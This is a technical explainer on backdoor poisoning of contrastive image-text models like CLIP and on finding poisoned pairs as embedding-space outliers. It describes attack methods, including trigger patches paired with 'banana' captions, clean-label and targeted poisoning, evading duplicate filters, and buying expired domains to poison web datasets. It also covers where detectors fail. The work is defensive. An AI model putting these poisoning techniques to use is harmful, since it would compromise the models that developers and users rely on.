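# Finding backdoored image-caption pairs as outliers in embedding space before contrastive pretraining

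## How a few poisoned pairs plant a backdoor in a contrastive model

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, trains a vision model on images and the text found with them on the web. Many later models that handle both images and text build on it. Nobody reads the training pairs one by one, so an attacker who controls a tiny share of them can teach the model to treat an image as something else whenever a certain mark appears in it. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. One defence is to search for the altered pairs before training the final model. An encoder turns each image into a vector, a detector scores how unusual the vector's surroundings are, and the defender discards the pairs with the highest scores. How well this works depends on what the attack does to the vectors, which follows from how CLIP trains.

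### Training by matching images to captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs and trained two networks on them together. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Both embeddings are points in one shared space, so an image can be compared directly with a caption. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

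Training goes batch by batch. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which only N are real, and the model has to give the real ones a higher similarity than the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. Write s<sub>jk</sub> for the similarity between image j and caption k. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make small, is then, in the form given by Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*:

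$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}$$

Each fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model gives to image j's own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for each caption, over all the images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it.

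Suppose a batch contains two pairs, and one image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other. At a temperature of 0.07, the model gives the right caption a probability of about 95%, which adds roughly 0.06 to the loss. If the two similarities were swapped, the probability would drop to about 5% and the contribution would rise to 2.9. Pairs whose image and caption lie far apart therefore dominate the loss, and training changes the encoders to bring them together, whether or not the caption accurately describes the image.

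The trained model has no fixed list of categories. To sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", embeds the captions, and assigns each photograph to the caption with the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images it was trained on. Backdoors usually show up in zero-shot classification.

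### The patch and the banana

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study these attacks on models that learn from images and text together. Huang and colleagues later reused its set-up with "banana" as the attacker's target, because the word is an ImageNet class and appears often in CC3M, the Conceptual Captions dataset of about 3 million pairs. Their trigger is a 16 × 16 square of interleaved black and white pixels, which covers about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image.

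To make a poisoned pair, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph, say of a dog, pastes the patch onto it and gives it a caption about a banana. In symbols the new image is

$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where x is the original, Δ the trigger pattern, m a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. For a patch, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. A small value across the whole picture gives a faint overlay instead, which is another common kind of trigger.

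The attacker repeats this with photographs of a dog, a truck, a beach, and so on. The pairs share only the patch in the photograph and the banana in the caption. The image encoder can lower the loss on all of them at once by moving the embedding of any patched image towards the region of banana captions. After training, a patched photograph of a truck that the model never saw also lands in that region.

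To poison an ordinary classifier, the attacker simply writes the wrong label, but a contrastive model also has a text encoder that can change during training. Carlini and Terzis point out that the loss would fall just as well if the text encoder moved the captions towards the images, which would leave the image encoder without a backdoor. They therefore searched the training data for captions containing the target word and used many different ones, reasoning that the model can more easily change how it handles one recurring image feature than move a whole set of sentences.

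The poison rate of such an attack is the share of training pairs that the attacker has altered or inserted. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), for example, 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 from CC3M make a poison rate of 0.3%, and the success rate is the percentage of patched ImageNet images that the model classifies as "banana". The attack should hardly change the model's accuracy on ordinary images. In their review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) treat this stealth as the defining property of a backdoor.

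In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every caption unchanged and adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention a banana. A person comparing an image with its caption would find nothing wrong except a small checkered square. This attack needs more poisoned pairs, as one would expect. Huang and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.07% to reach 95% success with a ResNet-50 image encoder, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary patch attack. The encoder can already match the image to its caption using the banana itself, so training should make it rely less on the patch.

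Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks one image and inserts it many times, each time with a different caption about bananas. The model then misclassifies only that image. Dataset builders run duplicate filters that could remove exact copies, but Carlini and Terzis note that adding a little random noise to the image or changing a few words in the caption evades these filters without weakening the attack.

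### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on CC3M for each setting of the backdoor attack, with between 150 and 1,500 poisoned images, using roughly 10,000 GPU-hours in total. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, or about 300 of 3 million images. Earlier clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers had needed to poison around 1% of the training data, a hundred times as much.

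In Carlini and Terzis's original experiment, the attack succeeded about half the time when 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned. Later papers that describe it as almost perfect at this rate are reporting a stronger result. Huang and colleagues reached 100% success at 0.01%, or about 230 poisoned pairs among the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. They wrote the poisoned captions from templates like those of the zero-shot classifier, whereas Carlini and Terzis restricted their backdoor attack to captions found in the dataset. This may explain part of the gap, though the two groups also used different optimisers and learning rates.

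At this poisoning rate, adding the patch to random images makes their embeddings much more similar. In the model that Carlini and Terzis examined, two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two random images with the patch had 0.78. Any detector that looks at a point's neighbours has to account for this clustering of patched images.

A patch of 4 × 4 pixels was large enough to plant the backdoor, but one of 2 × 2 was not. With fewer than about 300 poisoned images, the attack worked better when the patch was always in the same corner. With more, it worked better when the patch was placed at random. Larger models were easier to backdoor. An encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

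In the range Carlini and Terzis tested, a backdoor's strength depends far more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset, as long as that number is large enough. They trained on subsets of CC3M, because anything larger would have taken too much compute. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed about equally strong from 50,000 training pairs up to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it held up to a million pairs and then weakened at two and three million, which suggests that the required number grows slowly with the dataset. To save computing time, they didn't measure attack success directly, but measured how much more similar two patched images are than two ordinary ones, using eight models per data point.

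Their results for targeted poisoning don't fit either rule neatly. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time. Fifteen among the 15 million in YFCC, a set of captioned photographs from the web, succeeded 20% of the time. The poison rate was the same, but five times as many poisoned pairs succeeded half as often. The two datasets differ in more than size, though. The experiments in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attack through the captions, also needed more poisoned pairs on YFCC than on CC3M, and the paper gives YFCC's greater noise as the likely reason. When the same experiments varied the dataset size at a fixed poison rate, success rose steeply once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, in line with Carlini and Terzis. Language models seem to behave similarly. In the fine-tuning runs of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant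 Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned examples pushed attack success above 80% whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. These results don't establish what happens at a billion image-caption pairs.

### Buying a place in the dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get altered pairs into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines that assumption. It notes that, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, most large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images separately. *Theia* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the image dataset Incidents1M, which required a special downloader to handle the many dead links.

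Some links die because a domain's owner stops paying for it. Anybody can then buy the domain and serve any image at the old address, and whoever downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the ones for sale. At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. Later papers do not always repeat these figures correctly. Huang and colleagues give $10 for 0.01% and $10,000 for 0.1%, but in the original, $1,000 is enough for 0.1% of some datasets.

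| Dataset | Pairs (millions) | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | The same share in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| CC12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

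The first four columns come from Carlini and colleagues, and the last is size multiplied by share. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, the last column is the more worrying one, because the same money buys far more images in the large datasets than in the small ones.

Someone who buys an expired domain controls the images it serves but not their captions in the dataset. This is only a mild restriction, because an attacker who wants banana captions can search the public list for expired domains whose images already have them, then serve dog pictures with the trigger patch from those domains. Carlini and colleagues tested this approach on a local copy of LAION-400M, using targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they chose 1,000 images with fitting captions on domains they could have bought, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced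 them all with one unrelated picture. The trained model gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. They also tried to make a safety filter flag ten other harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with nine. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to change captions, but it comes from a single trained model and doesn't include a patch trigger.

An attacker who uses an expired domain also faces less uncertainty, because the address is already in the index and the content only has to pass filters applied after the download. Text planted on web pages has to be captured by a crawler and then survive filtering before it reaches a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the odds that it does.

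As a defense, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each original image and dropping every download that does not match. CC3M, CC12M and several LAION datasets now come with such hashes. However, this check also discards many harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, because websites resize and re-encode images. Hashes also don't protect against images that were poisoned before the maintainer first collected them. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already attacked CC3M or LAION-400M this way and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a reseller who was serving advertisements.

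### What the defender has to work with

A defender who cannot trust the data's source has to examine the data itself. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can poison the training set but cannot access the training process. The defender has the whole dataset and controls training, but does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target or which pairs are poisoned. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same assumptions in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, but also give the defender pretrained image and text encoders.

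The defender's tool is a score for each pair, here an outlier score computed from the pair's neighbours in embedding space, and a threshold above which pairs go. Since nobody knows the poison rate, there is no obviously right threshold, and what matters most is that poisoned pairs rank above clean ones. Two measures of the ranking recur in this literature. Take ten pairs, two of them poisoned, and two detectors that rank them from most to least suspicious:

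| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | clean | poisoned | poisoned | clean | clean |
| Detector B | poisoned | clean | clean | poisoned | clean |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pick one poisoned and one clean pair. With detector A, both poisoned pairs outrank seven of the eight clean ones, so the AUC is 14/16, or 87.5%. With detector B, one poisoned pair outranks all eight clean ones and the other outranks six, so the AUC is also 14/16. Random scores would give 50% on average.

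The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of clean pairs that the defender loses when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. With only two poisoned pairs, the threshold must catch both. Detector A then flags one clean pair out of eight, or 12.5%, and detector B flags two, or 25%. B flags twice as many clean pairs as A despite having the same AUC, because the AUC averages over the whole ranking while the false positive rate depends on the poisoned pairs that are hardest to find. Chen and colleagues use a stricter measure, the false positive rate when the threshold catches every poisoned pair.

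Real datasets have a far smaller share of poisoned pairs than this example. At a poison rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues' 2.3 million pairs contain about 230 poisoned ones. A detector that catches 95% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would catch about 218 of them, but it would also flag about 23,000 clean pairs, more than a hundred for each poisoned pair it finds.

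## What counts as an outlier: distance, density and dimensionality scores

Poisoned pairs are so rare among the millions in the dataset that filtering works only if their outlier scores rank near the very top. Several definitions of an outlier exist. All start from distances between embeddings, but they can rank the same points differently.

### Far from everything, or only from the neighbours

Suppose houses stand about 10 metres apart in a town and about 100 metres apart in a village. A lighthouse 5 kilometres off the village's shore is a global outlier because it is far from every other building. A cabin 60 metres beyond the town's last street is a local outlier because its surroundings are much emptier than those of the houses nearest to it, even though it is closer to other buildings than any house in the village is.

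| Building | Distance to nearby houses | The same distance for those houses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House in the town | 10 m | 10 m | 1 |
| House in the village | 100 m | 100 m | 1 |
| Cabin | 60 m | 10 m | 6 |
| Lighthouse | 5,000 m | 100 m | 50 |

Ranking the buildings by distance puts the lighthouse first, then the whole village, then the cabin, so any cutoff that includes the cabin also includes every house in the village. Ranking them by the ratio puts the lighthouse and the cabin at the top.

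In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) used 502 points in a plane to show a weakness in an earlier definition of outliers. The points form a loose cluster of 400 and a tight cluster of 100, plus two stray points. Under the earlier definition, a point is an outlier if at least a chosen share of the dataset lies farther from it than a chosen distance. One of the stray points sits just outside the tight cluster. If that gap is smaller than the usual spacing in the loose cluster, no choice of share and distance marks the stray point without also marking points in the loose cluster.

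The embeddings of a web dataset probably vary in density, with photographs of common subjects close together and clean photographs of rare subjects farther apart. A defender who ranks by distance alone may therefore remove the rare subjects first.

### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest score is the k-distance, which is the distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour in a reference set. The defender chooses k, and the reference set may be a random batch or the whole dataset. The point does not count as its own neighbour. Breunig and colleagues' definition also covers ties by requiring that at least k other points lie within the k-distance and at most k − 1 lie strictly closer.

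CLIP embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which can be converted to Euclidean distance. Two embeddings of length 1 with similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart. Carlini and Terzis measured a similarity of 0.1 between two random images and 0.78 between two random images with the patch, which correspond to distances of about 1.34 and 0.66.

Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, but distances can still reveal outliers that differ from the rest in many of those coordinates. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Schubert drew 10,000 random points with up to 1,000 independent coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew, all the distances became nearly equal, and so did the k-distances. Schubert then added a single point that came from a different process and lay two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. This point would not be recognizable as an outlier from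 any one coordinate, yet it stood out increasingly as coordinates were added.

Researchers disagree on whether the k-distance is a local or global score. Huang and colleagues group it with the local methods because it depends on nearby points. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, call it global because it is an absolute distance that doesn't account for how tightly packed the neighbours are. The second usage fits the example of the town and the village.

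Huang and colleagues also compare against isolation forest, another global method, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen coordinates. It gives high scores to points that end up alone after few splits, on average, across many random trees.

### Comparing a point's density with its neighbours'

Breunig and colleagues' local outlier factor, or LOF, divides the density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. It takes three steps. The first replaces the plain distance d(q, o) from a point q to its neighbour o with a reachability distance:

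$$\text{reach-dist}_k(q \leftarrow o) = \max\{k\text{-dist}(o),\; d(q,o)\}$$

If o has a k-distance of 0.3, a point 0.6 away keeps its true distance, while points 0.1 and 0.2 away both count as 0.3 away. This removes small random differences among points that are all close to o. The second step averages the reachability distances from q to its k nearest neighbours, written NN<sub>k</sub>(q), and inverts the average to get the local reachability density:

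$$\text{lrd}_k(q) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \text{reach-dist}_k(q \leftarrow o)\right)^{-1}$$

The last step compares this density with the neighbours' densities:

$$\text{LOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(q)}$$

Breunig and colleagues proved that a point deep inside an even cluster has an LOF close to 1, however dense or sparse the cluster is. They also bounded the LOF of any other point. For example, a stray point's LOF lies between 4 and 6 if its shortest reachability distance to its neighbours is four times the longest distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours, and its longest is six times their shortest.

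The simplified local outlier factor, SLOF, skips the reachability distance and uses 1 divided by the k-distance as the density. The formula becomes

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

With k = 2, suppose a suspect point has a k-distance of 0.6 and its two neighbours have k-distances of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing the point's k-distance by each neighbour's gives ratios of 2 and 3, so its SLOF is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. An ordinary point with the same neighbours and a k-distance of 0.25 has ratios of about 0.83 and 1.25, so its SLOF is about 1.04.

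SLOF takes less computation than LOF because it doesn't need the k-distances of the neighbours' neighbours, but its scores are noisier among ordinary points. On a set of very evenly spread points with no real outliers, Schubert found a highest LOF of 1.21 and a highest simplified score of 1.49. Schubert's simplified version differs slightly from the one above, though. Huang and colleagues credit SLOF to a 2014 paper by Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel, but Schubert's thesis and another paper by the same three, *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates* (2014), define it with the plain distances to all k neighbours instead of the k-distance. Anderberg and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and *DCFO* (2025) all use the k-distance.

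The formula fails when a point has at least k identical copies in the reference set, because its k-distance is then 0 and any ratio with that distance in the denominator is infinite or undefined. Breunig and colleagues either assume there are no duplicates or count only neighbours at distinct positions. A defender can't assume that web data has no duplicates, especially since targeted poisoning can insert the same image many times.

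The choice of k also determines how large a group of points can be and still count as outlying. Breunig and colleagues computed LOF for three clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the smallest cluster were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, while points in the middle one became outliers only at k = 45. Scores in the largest cluster stayed close to 1 throughout. When k is smaller than the group, a point's nearest neighbours can all belong to the group and have about the same local density as the point itself. A group of similar poisoned images can go undetected in the same way if enough of them are in the reference set. With a very small k, however, even evenly distributed data produce high scores by chance, so Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10.

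### Counting dimensions near a point

SLOF uses distances as a stand-in for density, but density is the number of points divided by volume, and doubling the radius of a ball in m dimensions multiplies its volume by 2<sup>m</sup>. A point whose k-distance is twice its neighbours' can therefore have half their density if m is 1, or about a thousandth of it if m is 10.

The right m is usually much smaller than the number of coordinates. Points in a space with a thousand coordinates may lie near a curved surface with ten dimensions, and the number of dimensions can vary from one part of the data to another. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures the dimensionality around a single point by how fast the number of points in a ball centered there grows with the ball's radius. If a ball of radius 1 holds 10 points and a ball of radius 2 holds 40, the dimensionality is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. If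 the larger ball holds 160, it is 4.

Michael Houle, a co-author of Anderberg and colleagues, gave the exact definition in 2017. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the point in question, and F′ its derivative. Then

$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r \, F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If F(r) is proportional to r<sup>m</sup>, the fraction equals m at every radius. Real data rarely follow such a simple law, so the fraction may not be a whole number.

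A finite dataset has no points at radii close to zero, so the defender has to estimate the limit from the distances r<sub>1</sub> ≤ … ≤ r<sub>k</sub> to the k nearest neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of m under which the observed distances are most probable. Suppose that within radius r<sub>k</sub> the probability grows as (r/r<sub>k</sub>)<sup>m</sup>. A neighbour at distance r<sub>i</sub> then has probability density m r<sub>i</sub><sup>m−1</sup>/r<sub>k</sub><sup>m</sup>. Adding the logarithms over all neighbours and setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

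$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Some versions leave out the k-th neighbour, whose logarithmic term is always 0, and divide by k − 1. Levina and Bickel derived an estimator of this kind in 2004, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks it among the most influential.

For neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the formula gives about 3.5, and for neighbours at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 it gives about 10.5. The second result is higher because the distances cluster near the largest one, as they do in a space of many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Four neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate; *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses 500 in its illustration.

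LID can also serve as an outlier score on its own. A point far from a cluster is nearly the same distance from all its neighbours, which makes its LID estimate high. If those distances are 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10, the estimate is about 66, although the cluster itself may have only a few dimensions. LID is an indirect measure of isolation, since doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged. A clean point in a region that really has many dimensions also gets a high value.

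### Putting the dimensionality into the ratio

The dimensionality-aware outlier score, DAO, which Anderberg and colleagues introduced, raises each of SLOF's ratios to the power of the neighbour's estimated LID:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\text{LID}}(o)}$$

For the suspect point discussed earlier, we take the dimensionality at both neighbours to be 4. A ball of radius 0.6 around the suspect contains 2 other points. A ball of radius 0.3 around the first neighbour also contains 2 other points, so one of radius 0.6 should contain about 2 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 32. That is 16 times as many points as in the same volume around the suspect, so the density is 16 times as high at the first neighbour. For the second neighbour, the factor is 3<sup>4</sup> = 81. DAO is the average of the two factors.

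| Point | k-distance | Ratios to the neighbours | SLOF | DAO with dimensionality 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.83 and 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.46 |

The exponent is the neighbour's LID because the calculation enlarges a ball around the neighbour. An isolated point's own LID estimate can be far too high, as in the example of 66.

If the dimensionality is 1 at every neighbour, the exponent disappears and DAO becomes SLOF. SLOF is therefore a density ratio that assumes the points lie along a line, where doubling the radius doubles the number of points. Anderberg and colleagues call this assumption implicit and theoretically unjustified.

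SLOF ranks the two points in the same order as DAO, and AUC depends only on the order, so the wide gap between 48.5 and 1.46 doesn't by itself make DAO the better detector. The exponent matters when dimensionality varies across the data. Suppose one point lies in a region of dimensionality 2 and its k-distance is twice that of each of its neighbours, while another lies in a region of dimensionality 10 and its k-distance is 1.5 times that of each of its neighbours. SLOF ranks the first point higher, with a score of 2 against 1.5. DAO ranks the second higher, because the density around it is about 58 times lower than around its neighbours, compared with 4 times lower for the first.

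The exponent also keeps DAO from depending on an arbitrary choice of distance. Many programs use 1 minus the cosine similarity, which for embeddings of length 1 is half the square of the distance used above. With this measure, the suspect's ratios become 4 and 9, and its SLOF rises from 2.5 to 6.5 even though the embeddings haven't changed. The LID estimates fall from 4 to 2, so DAO is still (4² + 9²)/2 = 48.5.

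Anderberg and colleagues tested the correction on 480 artificial datasets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster always had 8 dimensions, and the other had between 2 and 32. When both had 8, DAO, SLOF, LOF and the k-distance did equally well. As the difference grew, the other three fell behind DAO, and the k-distance lost almost one percentage point of AUC for each dimension of difference. This loss is expected from a global score like the k-distance, because points in the cluster with more dimensions lie farther apart and look like outliers.

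On 393 real datasets, DAO's advantage also tended to grow with the spread of LID values within a dataset, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.34 for its advantage over SLOF and 0.14 for its advantage over the k-distance. For every method, Anderberg and colleagues reported the value of k between 5 and 100 that gave the highest AUC. A defender with unlabelled web data could not choose k this way, because calculating AUC requires knowing which points are outliers. The datasets contained ordinary numerical measurements with at most 649 features, not embeddings from a contrastive model.

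DAO can do worse than SLOF if the LID estimates are poor, because an error in an exponent has a large effect. If the defender had estimated a dimensionality of 5 instead of 4 in the worked example, the suspect's score would have been 137.5. On the artificial datasets, DAO worked best with maximum-likelihood estimates and with a related method that uses the distances between neighbours. When the estimates came from a neural network, DAO sometimes did worse than SLOF and LOF.

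### Why no class labels are needed

Most earlier detectors of backdoored training data were designed for ordinary classifiers, where every image has one label from a fixed list. Activation clustering takes all the images with one label and splits the network's internal activations for them into two clusters. If an attacker has labelled patched photographs of dogs as bananas, those photographs tend to form their own cluster, usually the smaller one. Spectral signatures also works one label at a time. It finds the direction in which the images' feature vectors vary most around their average, and flags the images farthest from the average along that direction. Both methods rely on labels to group the mislabelled dogs with the real bananas.

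CC3M has captions instead of labels. One caption may mention a banana, a monkey and a market, and another may describe a banana without using the word. A defender could group the captions by keyword, but without knowing the target would have to try every plausible word. The defender could also group the embeddings into artificial classes, but this only helps if the poisoned images end up in the same classes as enough clean ones. Huang and colleagues left out detectors that need labels and compared their scores only with methods applicable to CLIP.

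LOF, SLOF and DAO compare each point with its nearest neighbours, so they need only distances. They are easier to mislead than a comparison with known clean examples, because a poisoned pair can look ordinary if most of its neighbours are also poisoned.

### Rare, but not necessarily malicious

Breunig and colleagues quote the statistician Douglas Hawkins, who defined an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others as to arouse suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. A backdoor attack is one such mechanism, but there are many innocent ones. For example, Breunig and colleagues applied LOF to ice hockey players' points scored, penalty minutes and a measure of the goals scored while they were on the ice. The two strongest outliers, Vladimir Konstantinov (LOF 2.4) and Matthew Barnaby (LOF 2.0), were real players with unusual records.

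Huang and colleagues ranked the original CC3M images by DAO, without planting any attack. The top-ranked images included placeholders that websites serve in place of deleted photographs, with a message that the image is no longer available. They were still paired with the old captions. Such pairs are useless for training and it makes sense to remove them, but they are not evidence of an attacker.

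The size of a score isn't enough to identify an outlier either. Huang and colleagues write that a DAO score above 1 indicates a likely outlier, yet the ordinary point in the worked example scores 1.46. The exponent raises ratios above 1 more than it lowers ratios below 1, so random variation among ordinary points pushes the average up. The scale also differs between datasets. The highest LOF was 2.4 for those three hockey statistics, while Breunig and colleagues found outliers with scores of up to 7 in a collection of television images. Schubert and colleagues point out that LOF comes with little guidance on when a value is large enough to be significant.

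A score below 1 can also be suspicious, because it means that a point's surroundings are denser than its neighbours'. Anderberg and colleagues note that an unusual concentration of data is also an anomaly, but they designed DAO to find only anomalies in sparse regions. A defender who discards the points with the highest scores will therefore keep those in unusually dense regions.

A defender would need evidence beyond the outlier score to show that a high-scoring pair belongs to a backdoor. They could, for example, look for a feature that the pair shares with other suspicious pairs, paste it onto unrelated images, and check whether the trained model assigns all of those images to the same target.

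## Isolated point or tight cluster: the effect of the reference set

Two defences rank training examples by k-distance and discard opposite ends of the ranking. Huang and colleagues flag a pair when its 16th nearest neighbour is unusually far away, while *DIFT*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, flags an image when its k-th nearest neighbour is unusually close. Both methods work well in their own experiments, and both rely on the same effect: training on poisoned data draws images with the trigger into one region of embedding space. They differ in where they look for neighbours. Huang and colleagues' method searches a random batch, which at a low poison rate seldom contains a second poisoned pair, whereas DIFT searches the whole training set, which contains every poisoned example.

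### How many poisoned companions a pair has

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 0.01% of 2.3 million pairs, or 230, and the defender scores the dataset in random batches of 2,048. Each poisoned pair then shares its batch with an average of 2,047 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.2 other poisoned pairs. About four in five share it with none, and the chance of sharing it with 16 is practically zero. A poisoned pair's 16th nearest neighbour is therefore clean and lies outside the region where the triggered images cluster. If the defender searches the whole dataset instead, the search includes all 229 other poisoned pairs, and the 16th nearest neighbour is almost certainly one of them.

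In a hypothetical example of how this affects the scores, triggered images lie about 0.1 from one another and about 1.0 from the nearest clean images, while a typical clean image's 16th-nearest neighbour in a batch is 0.6 away.

| | Batch of 2,048 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| k-distance of a clean image | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| k-distance of a poisoned image | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SLOF of the poisoned image | 1.67 | 1 |

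The clean k-distance halves because the whole dataset has about 1,100 times as many points in the same space. In a region of dimensionality 10, that shortens distances by a factor of 1,100<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 2. The poisoned image's k-distance falls by a factor of ten, to well below the clean one.

Computed over the whole dataset, the poisoned image's SLOF score is an ordinary 1, like that of points inside any compact group much larger than k. A defender who used SLOF on the whole dataset with k = 16 would miss this cluster whether they looked for the highest or the lowest scores.

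In general, a poisoned pair has about n × p poisoned companions in a reference set of n pairs with poison rate p. The pair looks isolated if k is well above that number and crowded if k is well below it.

| Poison rate | Companions in a batch of 2,048 | Companions in 2.3 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 20 | 23,000 |
| 5% | 102 | 115,000 |
| 10% | 205 | 230,000 |

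With k = 16 and batches of 2,048, the expected number of poisoned pairs in a batch equals k at a poison rate of 16/2,048, or about 0.8%. The change from isolated points to a tight cluster is somewhat gradual because the number of poisoned pairs varies between batches. Even at 1%, about 13% of poisoned pairs would have fewer than 16 other poisoned pairs in their batch.

The same arithmetic applies to groups that no attacker planted. For example, CC3M contains 798 similar birthday-cake images that share one caption, and each would have, on average, about 0.7 of the others in its batch. Points in any small, compact group far from the rest of the data should look isolated in a batch and crowded in the full dataset.

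### Raising the poison rate

Huang and colleagues also measured detection at much higher poison rates, up to 10%. If detection depended only on the number of poisoned pairs, their scores should stop working near 0.8%.

LID, used as a score on its own, comes close to this prediction. Its AUC falls from 69.82% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.29% at 1%. An AUC that close to zero means that nearly every poisoned pair ranks below nearly every clean one, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 99.71%. But the defender doesn't know the poison rate, and so doesn't know whether to reverse the ranking.

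The AUC is already low at 0.1%, where a poisoned pair has only two companions on average. The formula for LID may explain this. If all 16 neighbours lie between 0.95 and 1 times the k-distance, the estimate is about 40. Moving two of them to a fifth of the k-distance lowers it to about 4.5, although the k-distance stays the same. One or two close companions can therefore hide a poisoned pair from LID, which is high only when all the neighbours are almost equally far away.

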